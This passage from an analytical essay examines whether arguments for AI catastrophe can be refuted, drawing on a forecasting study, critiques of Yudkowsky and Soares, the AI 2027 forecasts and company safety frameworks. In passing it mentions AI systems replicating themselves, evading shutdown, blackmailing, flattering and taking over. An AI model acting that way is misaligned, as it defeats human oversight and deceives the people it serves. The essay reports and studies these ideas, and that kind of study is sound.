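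The investment row is more relevant to the feasibility premise, but companies might cut spending by that much because progress had stopped, or because of a financial crash or a change in the law. Participants mostly treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like in 2030, so their 10% is an average over all these explanations. An investor who wanted to know whether the technology had reached a limit would have to find out why spending had fallen.

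Failure at coding is the only result in the table that is simply a lack of ability. It would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 16% and have no effect on the median sceptic. Both groups expected AI to pass, with medians of 65% and 70%.

Success in mathematics would change their minds even less. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not. The answer would not change the median sceptic's forecast.

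The last row concerns METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could plan their own replication, obtain what they needed for it and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The tests had to take place in real conditions or close simulations. If nobody found these abilities in seven years, the median would fall only from 25% to about 23%. Such a small drop would be expected, because the forecasters already thought the finding unlikely by 2030.

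The participants also answered a slightly different version of this question in ten minutes, and the concerned group's median after a "no" was 12%. Starting from 25%, that implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 instead of 0.9. A "no" would therefore be fairly good evidence against catastrophe according to the ten-minute answers, but almost no evidence according to the hour-long ones. The hour-long answers probably deserve more weight, but a difference this large is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

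### What would worry the sceptics

The sceptics were unimpressed by chains of theoretical argument and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world.

| Event by 2030 | Chance the sceptics gave it | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then within three years another with 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
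| An AI, acting on its own initiative, changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 0.3–0.4% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.10% |
| An evaluator finds that leading AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

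(For the election question Rosenberg and colleagues give two slightly different sets of medians, hence the ranges.)

These changes are large in relative terms. A finding of autonomous replication would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten but leave the concerned group's median at 25%. Some concerned participants thought such a finding would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others thought it would be good news because testers had caught the problem in time, and some thought the two effects might cancel out.

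Even after two AI disasters that had killed more than 100,000 people, the sceptics would still think a catastrophe unlikely, with a median probability just above 1%. This is partly because catastrophe is defined so strictly that almost no surviving society would qualify. It is also because there is a limit to how far people can expect to change their minds. Someone who starts at 0.1% has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%.

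One sceptic ran into this limit during the project. They had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.000001%, then said on a call that there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that the forecast was already too low and decided to raise it tenfold. Their final forecast was 0.0001%.

The fifth row concerns progress in lethal technology. This was one of the most informative questions for the sceptics, because many of them doubted that anything could kill every human in a short time. The median concerned participant's forecast would be 25% whatever the answer, presumably because they already assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find a method.

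Six questions were worthless to the median member of both groups. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030, whether the government would require testing before release, and whether AI would write successful apps and publishable review articles by itself. Commentators often cite such things as signs of how dangerous AI is becoming. Some participants pointed out that the US economy had grown at about 4% before without AI. Some questions may also have been poorly worded. One asked for four peer-reviewed examples of AI pursuing instrumental goals such as gaining resources. Both groups cared about this tendency, but some participants thought four papers would be easy to produce.

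### Which answers would narrow the gap

An event can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer together. For this the study used a second measure, value of discrimination, which compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they expect to be once they know the answer. The distance between Alice's probability *a* and Bob's probability *b* is

D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a* ‖ *b*) + KL(*b* ‖ *a*),

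and the value of discrimination is

VOD = D(now) − [*w* × D(if C happens) + (1 − *w*) × D(if C does not happen)].

Alice and Bob may disagree about how likely C is, so *w* is a compromise between their probabilities. The researchers converted each probability into odds, multiplied the two together, took the square root and converted the result back into a probability. A positive VOD means that learning the answer should narrow the disagreement between Alice and Bob, and a negative VOD means that it should widen it.

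Suppose Alice is 99% sure that human-level AI is coming and Bob is 1% sure, but both would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it came. If it did not come, Alice would still say 60%, because she also fears other kinds of AI, while Bob would say 0.4%. Their current estimates of catastrophe are 60% and 1%, which gives a D of 1.28. D would fall to 0 if human-level AI arrived and rise to 1.53 if it did not. Using 50% as a compromise probability that it arrives, the expected D is about 0.77. The VOD, which is the expected reduction in D, is therefore about 0.52, so learning whether human-level AI arrives should remove 40% of their disagreement.

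No real question came close to this. The best was about autonomous replication. One of its two versions was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The figures for the median pair, under the study's aliases, were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
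| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if evaluators report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22%, and the expected fall in D is 5.35%. The gap of 22.7 percentage points should shrink by about one point. Nearly all of that change comes from Yael. If the finding comes, she becomes more worried, Blake barely moves, and they end up further apart. They come closer only if 2030 passes without it, so the main effect of the study's most useful shared test would be to make worried people slightly less worried.

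The question that would most widen the gap was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which was also the concerned group's most informative question due by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not change their forecasts at all, and one of them remarked that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics' own most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Participants seem to have reasoned that if people they trust had changed their minds by 2030, there would be good evidence for doing so, rather than meaning that they would simply copy their peers. That is sensible, but it is a weak refuting condition because it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

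### The two groups agreed about feasibility

Sceptics and concerned participants agreed that people can probably build AI that surpasses them in most work. The organisers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

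This is a fairly strong version of the feasibility premise, with a date attached, and people chosen for their doubts about AI risk accepted it. But the groups disagreed about when AI would become far more capable than humans, rather than just better. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven said it would never happen.

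The sceptics expected such a long delay because they thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also thought society might hold powerful AI back. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop it by 2100 but not deploy it widely was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Two sceptics expected AI to run short of useful training data, and said in interviews that they would change their view of its progress if it could learn from sensory data as humans do. This is one of the few conditions in the study that bear directly on feasibility, although they set no date or test for it.

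The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, and the ratio between them fell from roughly 200 to about 30. Most of the remaining gap came from different views about how fast AI would pull ahead, what goals it would have and how well society would respond.

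Forecasts of economic growth suggest that the two groups may agree less about feasibility than they appear to. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before the end of 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Anyone who thinks AI could outperform people at nearly all economic work without producing such growth must expect that AI to arrive late, spread slowly or be less useful than the definition implies.

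Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The first group saw the growth as a sign of how capable AI had become, while the second argued that AI could hardly produce so much for people unless people had learned to control it. The same observation could therefore support the feasibility premise and count against a catastrophe.

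### How far to trust the numbers

Each group had eleven people, and a different eleven could have produced a different ranking. The researchers tested this by drawing many simulated groups from the real participants.

Only a few rankings were robust. Among the sceptics, even the top question ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of most of the rest was mostly noise.

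Medians also cannot be combined as if they came from one person. The sceptics' median probability of serious harm from AI, which included extinction, mass death and widespread misery, was 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. These add up to nearly 40%, but their median probability of no such harm in the whole thousand years was 70%, which leaves only 30%. The likelihood ratios in the first table have the same weakness, since the person at the median before an event may not be the person at the median after it.

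Forecasters sometimes reversed an answer after more thought. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question, their median forecast, assuming two escalating AI disasters, was 37%. In the hour-long version it was 17%, below their starting median, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The researchers discarded thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

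Some evidence suggests that people do not know what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but three of them lowered theirs during the project because of how governments and the public were responding. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who fears AI might imagine a system resisting a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory test that only technically meets the criteria. They could then give very different answers but still react the same way to the actual event.

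### What has happened since

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected.

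This matters for an argument that one reader made in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study. The reader wrote that if a long argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that the argument is not good enough. How strong a sign it is depends on whether those records carry over to AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with results on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Those questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so the result is only a rough guide to anyone's judgement about AI. It gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk.

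Most of the 2023 questions remain open until 2030, and the growth question until 2070. A single disaster or evaluator's finding could resolve some of them early. The results that would reassure the concerned group about AI's abilities take longer, because nobody can confirm before the deadline that AI has failed the coding test or that evaluators have found no autonomous replication.

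## Have proponents of the risk arguments named refuting conditions?

Proponents have given many dates for the arrival of powerful AI and described some findings that would reassure them about its goals. They have said much less about what would persuade them that people could defeat a hostile superintelligence. Some critics say that the best-known proponents have made no testable claims.

### The charge

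The fullest version of the complaint that the risk arguments are unfalsifiable is Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the debate. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about systems weaker than a superintelligence, and they call one that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a live example of a hostile superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave well, yet have said each time that the development was compatible with their theory.

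Most of the essay disputes the premise about AI's goals. It rejects the book's analogy between training an AI and biological evolution, and argues that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, looks human rather than alien. These objections don't address what AI could do if it tried. As The Argument points out, the book explicitly makes AI's ability to destroy humanity a separate premise.

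The essay doesn't challenge feasibility, and two of its authors have made forecasts that take rapid progress seriously. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that collects and grades forecasts, records Besiroglu's bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years.

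The essay comes closest to the takeover premise when it discusses what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. After it, any attempt would succeed, so safety methods that people could test only on weak systems have to work the first time on strong ones. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies improve step by step. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and people can notice problems and fix them.

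Here the two sides disagree about something people could observe. People would have time to learn if AI systems spent years able to resist control in some settings but not others, and people kept regaining it, but not if AI went from harmless to unstoppable within weeks. Slow progress would not refute the takeover premise, though, because AI could still eventually become strong enough to win. The essay allows for this in its own comparison, in which many generations of genetic engineering produce enhanced humans who could easily defeat everyone else. It argues only that people would have had time to make the process safe.

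### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, in an online discussion of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone that confident should be able to predict something new about the years before extinction. Yudkowsky answers this kind of criticism by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between, which Barnett called a cop-out.

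Others in the discussion offered examples where Yudkowsky's answer is clearly right. Scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing what the weather will be in two months. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute might decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

These examples also show that the answer requires a theory that has already passed tests along the path to the endpoint. Those tests are why people trust the endpoint in each case. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched large numbers of such atoms decay, and the same theory predicts that half will be gone after one minute and three-quarters after two. Climate models that reach 2100 also make predictions for 2040 and 2070. One participant gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth and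 may not know what colour it is, but can say where it will be next week.

Leonardo da Vinci's reasoning about flight is a better analogy for the feasibility premise. He saw that birds fly and inferred that people could too, centuries before anyone knew how. Human brains are similar evidence that thinking machines are possible, and they are a good reason to believe the undated premise even without an account of how to build such machines. The takeover premise has weaker support from its closest analogy, humanity's power over other animals, which Carlsmith found suggestive but far from conclusive. Barnett made a related objection to the comparison with chess programs. The rules of chess settle in advance who the two sides are, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and what counts as winning. Nobody has shown that all AIs would be on one side against all humans, or that an AI that "won"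 would kill people rather than just become richer than them.

### Do sceptics face the same demand?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who shares many of MIRI's worries, gave a different reply in the same discussion. He said that a theory is testable only relative to a rival theory. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will stay harmless" predict the same events until it is too late to act, then evidence before that point can't favor either one, and the second is no more testable than the first. Critics who prefer the second must already have some reason to think it more likely.

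The reply is correct but incomplete, because two rival claims can differ in how easily evidence could refute them. Another participant compared the claim that Jesus will return, which no single uneventful day could refute, with the claim that he won't. Kokotajlo answered that each uneventful day should still slightly lower confidence in the first claim. But for a claim without a date, such as "AI will eventually take over", the reductions may be too small to matter. The two sides can remedy this by finding dated predictions they disagree about, and a critic has supplied some. Taylor quotes Barnett as expecting *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, to look roughly correct until around 2029, but also as expecting US economic growth not to exceed 15% in any year up to then.

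Kokotajlo also complained that the critics had changed their position. By his account, MIRI said that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, and nearly everyone else denied both claims. When the first claim began to look right, he says, they accepted it and called the second unfalsifiable. He is right that the evidence on feasibility has shifted towards the proponents' view. This is some reason to trust their judgement, but it is little evidence about who would win a conflict, because someone can correctly predict what people will build and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

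Sceptics also make forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Opposing speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, forecast that personal AI assistants would block persuasive attacks by other AIs, and argued that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Both claims could turn out wrong. Some sceptics have gone further, such as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who stated limits they expect AI not to pass in forecasting and persuasion.

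Some defenders reject the demand for tests altogether. After the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea of extinction from AI unscientific in June 2023, Mowshowitz (2023) collected the responses in *AI 17 The Litany*. The AI researcher David Krueger argued that governments make economic and military policy without decisive experiments. Another researcher, known as Davidad, said that "unscientific" is a fair reason not to defer to worried experts, but not evidence that they are wrong. Both points are sound, but an argument about extinction contains factual claims, for example about how much an AI could achieve from inside a data centre. People can collect evidence on those claims even if they can't test the conclusion.

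### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Yudkowsky has made one general claim about feasibility that evidence could count against. He wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that human ability and human learning speed will not limit advanced AI. His example was AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. MIRI begins its own summary of the danger with the same claim, that there is no ceiling at human level. If AI reached human level across most kinds of work and then stayed there for many years despite growing investment, that would be strong evidence against the claim, though neither document specifies how many years. AlphaZero is a favourable example because a program can check immediately under the rules of Go whether it has won, and much human work has no such test.

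The book's online supplement makes a claim that is harder to test. A hostile review, *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, quotes the supplement as saying that if obstacles to superintelligence remain, researchers "will probably surmount them". The history of AI gives this some support, but someone who expects researchers to overcome every obstacle eventually can't treat any particular obstacle as evidence against feasibility. The claim would be testable if it specified an obstacle and the year by which researchers would overcome it.

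Yudkowsky has also not given a firm date in recent years. When someone suggested in 2025 that humanity had five years left, he answered that this was a lot of time, then explained that he was partly joking. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made a more usable statement in 2025, when he said his best guess agreed with a strong chance that all humans would be "(effectively) dead" within six years, or by 2031.

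Yudkowsky did attach dates to his early forecasts, which failed. When he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, by 2010. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* also lists his forecast that the "singularity", runaway change driven by minds smarter than ours, would come by 2021. The researcher Ben Garfinkel collected examples like these in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's level of alarm without knowing about his mistakes. He also had the impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career.

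Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that he was mostly not addressing the arguments themselves. Other critics add that Yudkowsky expected a small group to program a self-improving AI, and that he played down neural networks and computing power, which turned out to matter enormously. His defenders reply that he took advanced AI seriously in the 1990s, when almost nobody else did, and that today's general-purpose systems are closer to what he expected than to the separate, specialised programs his opponents favoured. His record is a good reason to give less weight to his predicted dates and his confidence, but it is very little evidence against the premises, which other people defend on other grounds.

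A remembered prediction is weaker evidence than a written forecast. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticised people who claim a record of successful predictions that nobody can check. In a related argument, one of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded that he deserved no public credit for thinking that a forecasting website expected AI too late, because he had not clearly said so beforehand or specified by how much.

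### The mathematics olympiad bet

Yudkowsky once agreed on a test with an informed opponent, Paul Christiano. Christiano expected AI to improve smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In an exchange that began in late 2021, they looked for an event on which their views differed and chose whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, settling the bet, which Longterm Wiki records as a win for Yudkowsky.

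The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky's. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.84 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.91, and the same person should have moved only to 48%. A failure would therefore have done little to discredit Yudkowsky's view, although Christiano accepted the same terms.

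The bet was about how fast AI would progress. A result that came sooner than either bettor expected makes earlier dates for powerful AI more plausible. It also gives some support to takeover scenarios that depend on a sudden jump, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI would win a conflict with humanity.

### Kokotajlo and the AI 2027 forecasts

Kokotajlo has made his views easier to refute than most proponents have, and Barnett said in their 2024 discussion that he would not call them unfalsifiable. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario AI takes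 over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The group later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%.

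The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. The table uses three milestones. A "superhuman coder" does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. An "automated coder" exists when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

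| Date of forecast | Milestone | When the forecasters expected it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Around 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: probably in 2027 |

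In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the change. Part of it came from measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete, which METR tracks by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That may well have been the right judgement, but a forecaster who can change the threshold can also explain away a missed date. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. It added two further methods,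 one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on companies' revenue.

The revision in November followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They had not expected this. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it could not be tested if a government imposed one.

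The forecasts lengthened when progress was slow and shortened when it was fast, which is how evidence about feasibility should affect them. The takeover half of the scenario has had no comparable test. The authors have so far graded predictions about what AI can do and how companies and governments are responding, and nothing before the scenario's final months would show whether people could stop an AI that turned on them.

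Other scenarios that give dates have the same gap. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read set of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. It lists his forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 as open because the deadline had not passed. It lists his forecast of superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s as pending.

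### Christiano, Karnofsky, Cotra and Bengio

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks that progress may be very rapid, and in a November 2026 podcast he warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He also called for a pause until people can better control and secure AI. Whether a takeover has happened by the end of 2027 will therefore be informative, but how informative depends on the probability he had in mind. If he gave a takeover in that period a 10% chance, its absence would be only weak evidence against his view.

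Karnofsky's argument from numbers, described earlier, contains no deadline. But in 2021 he gave a separate forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He put it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These figures imply how his confidence should fall. If 2036 passes without such AI, the chance that it comes by 2100 drops only from 67% to about 63%:

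(0.67 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.63.

If transformative AI has not arrived by 2060, Karnofsky's estimates imply that the chance of it arriving this century drops to about one third. He therefore did, in effect, state a refuting condition for feasibility, but it would take nearly forty years to weaken the premise much.

Cotra's 2020 report used an explicit model to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. If developers used far more computing power than the model's estimate and no such AI appeared, the model would be wrong. This would not refute the premise that such AI is feasible at some point, because the developers' methods might be the cause of the failure.

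The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the most prominent people to have warned of extinction. MIRI cites him as a signatory of a 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a single sentence saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The statement contains no probability, date or test, so his signature is evidence of what a leading expert believes but not of what would change his mind.

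### What would reassure Mowshowitz

In *AI 17 The Litany*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, named three developments that would substantially lower his estimated probability of doom: progress in controlling current systems, especially at the first attempt; progress in understanding how they work internally; and a clear case of a less intelligent system aligning a more intelligent one without outside help. He could think of no single experiment that would bring his estimate below 1% without being either absurdly unlikely to succeed or very dangerous to run.

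All three developments concern whether people can control AI's goals, as did the results that most reassured the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting study. They would lower his overall estimate but barely affect the feasibility and takeover premises. If he is already convinced that superintelligence is possible and would win, this may be the most sensible place to look for reassurance. But someone who doubts either claim learns little from his list.

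Proponents disagree about what an AI would need to take over. Davidad claimed that AI is dangerous only because the modern world has so much infrastructure for it to use. He suggested that a superhuman AI in 1823, with its own server farm and nuclear power station, could do nothing worse than blow up the power station. Mowshowitz thought it would still win fairly quickly if it had a terminal to talk to people through, by being helpful and persuasive until they had built what it needed. Evidence that persuasion has firm limits should therefore matter a good deal on Mowshowitz's view, while evidence about automated industry should matter more on Davidad's.

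### Would six months of survival refute the argument?

A commenter on that post offered a much bolder condition. They would put the chance of doom below 1% if humanity still existed six months after AI became able to write non-trivial papers in physics and mathematics.

The reader reasoned that research would become 200 times cheaper if an AI could write a mediocre but correct paper for $50 of computing power, since a graduate student's salary for the same work comes to $10,000. The reader therefore expected fifty years of progress within months in any field that does not depend on physical experiments, including AI safety, and predicted that either AI would kill everyone soon afterwards or researchers would solve the safety problem.

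It is harder than it looks to decide when AI has met the condition. Another commenter soon pointed to a report of an AI-written paper and asked whether the reader now expected to die within six months. The reader answered that the paper was not in physics or mathematics and that people had given the AI too much help. When pressed on the word "non-trivial", the reader said AI papers would have to build on one another coherently.

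AI met a loose version of the physics condition in late 2025, when the physicist Stephen Hsu published an article in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5. Another physicist called the article nonsense, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit remarked, in the comments on his post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, that Hsu is also an AI entrepreneur with a reason to promote such work. If the article counts, and if AI had done as much in mathematics by then, the six months ended in mid-2026 and the reader's estimate should already be below 1%. A stricter standard would require substantial results that AI found largely by itself. AI was producing those by the second half of 2026, so by that standard the deadline falls in the first half of 2027.

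A further stage the reader described, in which AI replaces theoretical physicists and mathematicians altogether, would be even harder to date. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) argues that physicists' use of AI for most of their work will spread unevenly and depend on hiring, funding and the rules of each subfield.

Whatever the date, surviving six months should not move most people nearly that far. Someone who starts at 50% needs a likelihood ratio of about 1/99 to reach 1%. Since everyone survives the six months if there is no doom, this person must think that doom, if it is coming, has only about a 1% chance of taking longer than that. Someone who thinks that only 30% of the possible disasters would happen within six months has a ratio of 0.7 and should move from 50% to about 41%.

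Other commenters gave reasons to expect a delay. The first AI able to write papers might be slow and expensive to run. It might only match an average scientist, while the best 1% produce most important advances. Its developers might restrict it for safety, or its few good ideas might be lost among millions of plausible but worthless papers. Progress might also have to wait for new chip factories. One commenter said that survival would rule out some of the most dangerous possibilities and leave many slower ones.

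The reason for survival would also be unclear, since AI might not have tried to take over, and survival would be weak evidence about what a stronger successor would do. The arrival of AI that can do research in physics and mathematics is evidence for feasibility. The reader helpfully named an observation and a deadline, but the condition is a good test only of the claim that disaster follows almost immediately once AI can do research.

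### Companies' safety thresholds

AI companies also say in advance which findings would change their behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or greatly speeding up AI research. Each company tests its models for these abilities and promises stronger precautions if it finds them. Otherwise, it can release the model with lighter precautions, but it repeats the tests on the next one. In these frameworks, the companies write a great deal about which results should increase concern but hardly anything about how many negative results, over how many years, should reduce it.

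OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did the same in an interview that *AI 17 The Litany* quotes. Asked how he would know when to slow down, he gave three signs: models improving in ways that people don't fully understand, society suffering significant disruption, or safety research falling behind what the next model was likely to do. Connor Leahy, who runs another AI company, asked whether all three had not already happened. Mowshowitz agreed that at least the first, read literally, had happened, and he found the whole list very vague. Altman did not say what signs would show that it was safe to speed up.

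This one-sidedness makes sense for deciding what precautions to take, because a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. It is less useful for finding out whether the premises are true. A company could make the same tests informative in both directions by publishing, before it trains a model, the probability that the model will reach each threshold. If its models kept falling short of thresholds it had expected them to reach, that would be evidence against its view of how fast AI is improving.

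## What would a lasting capability plateau look like, and has there been one?

AI has not recently hit a capability plateau, meaning a long period in which the best systems stop improving despite growing effort and resources. On the broadest index of AI ability, the longest flat period since the start of 2023 lasted just under a year and ended in February 2024. Progress then picked up, and it was faster still in 2026. But a plateau could begin soon without anyone noticing at first, because growth that is about to level off looks almost the same as growth that will continue.

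### What would not count

The most common false sign of a plateau is flat scores on a test that has become too easy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, tend to have little room left to rise within one to three years.

Slow product releases could also look like a plateau, since companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November 2026 a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. If companies held such models back for two years, public scores would stay flat while AI kept improving.

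Progress might also stop because investors withdrew their money, or because people decided to stop it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly. Nine candidates for governor in the United States wanted to pause new data centres, according to *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026). Such policies, like the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, would not settle what people are able to build.

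### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single benchmarks wear out so quickly, Epoch AI combines 41 of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which is harder, and it can then place models that never took the same test on one scale. For each benchmark it fits a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>),

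where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 would score 12% on it, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 170 would score 98%. Ten more points of ability would then add less than two percentage points, so testers would need a harder benchmark to see the improvement.

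The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it has no maximum. Only differences between models and changes in the rate of progress are meaningful.

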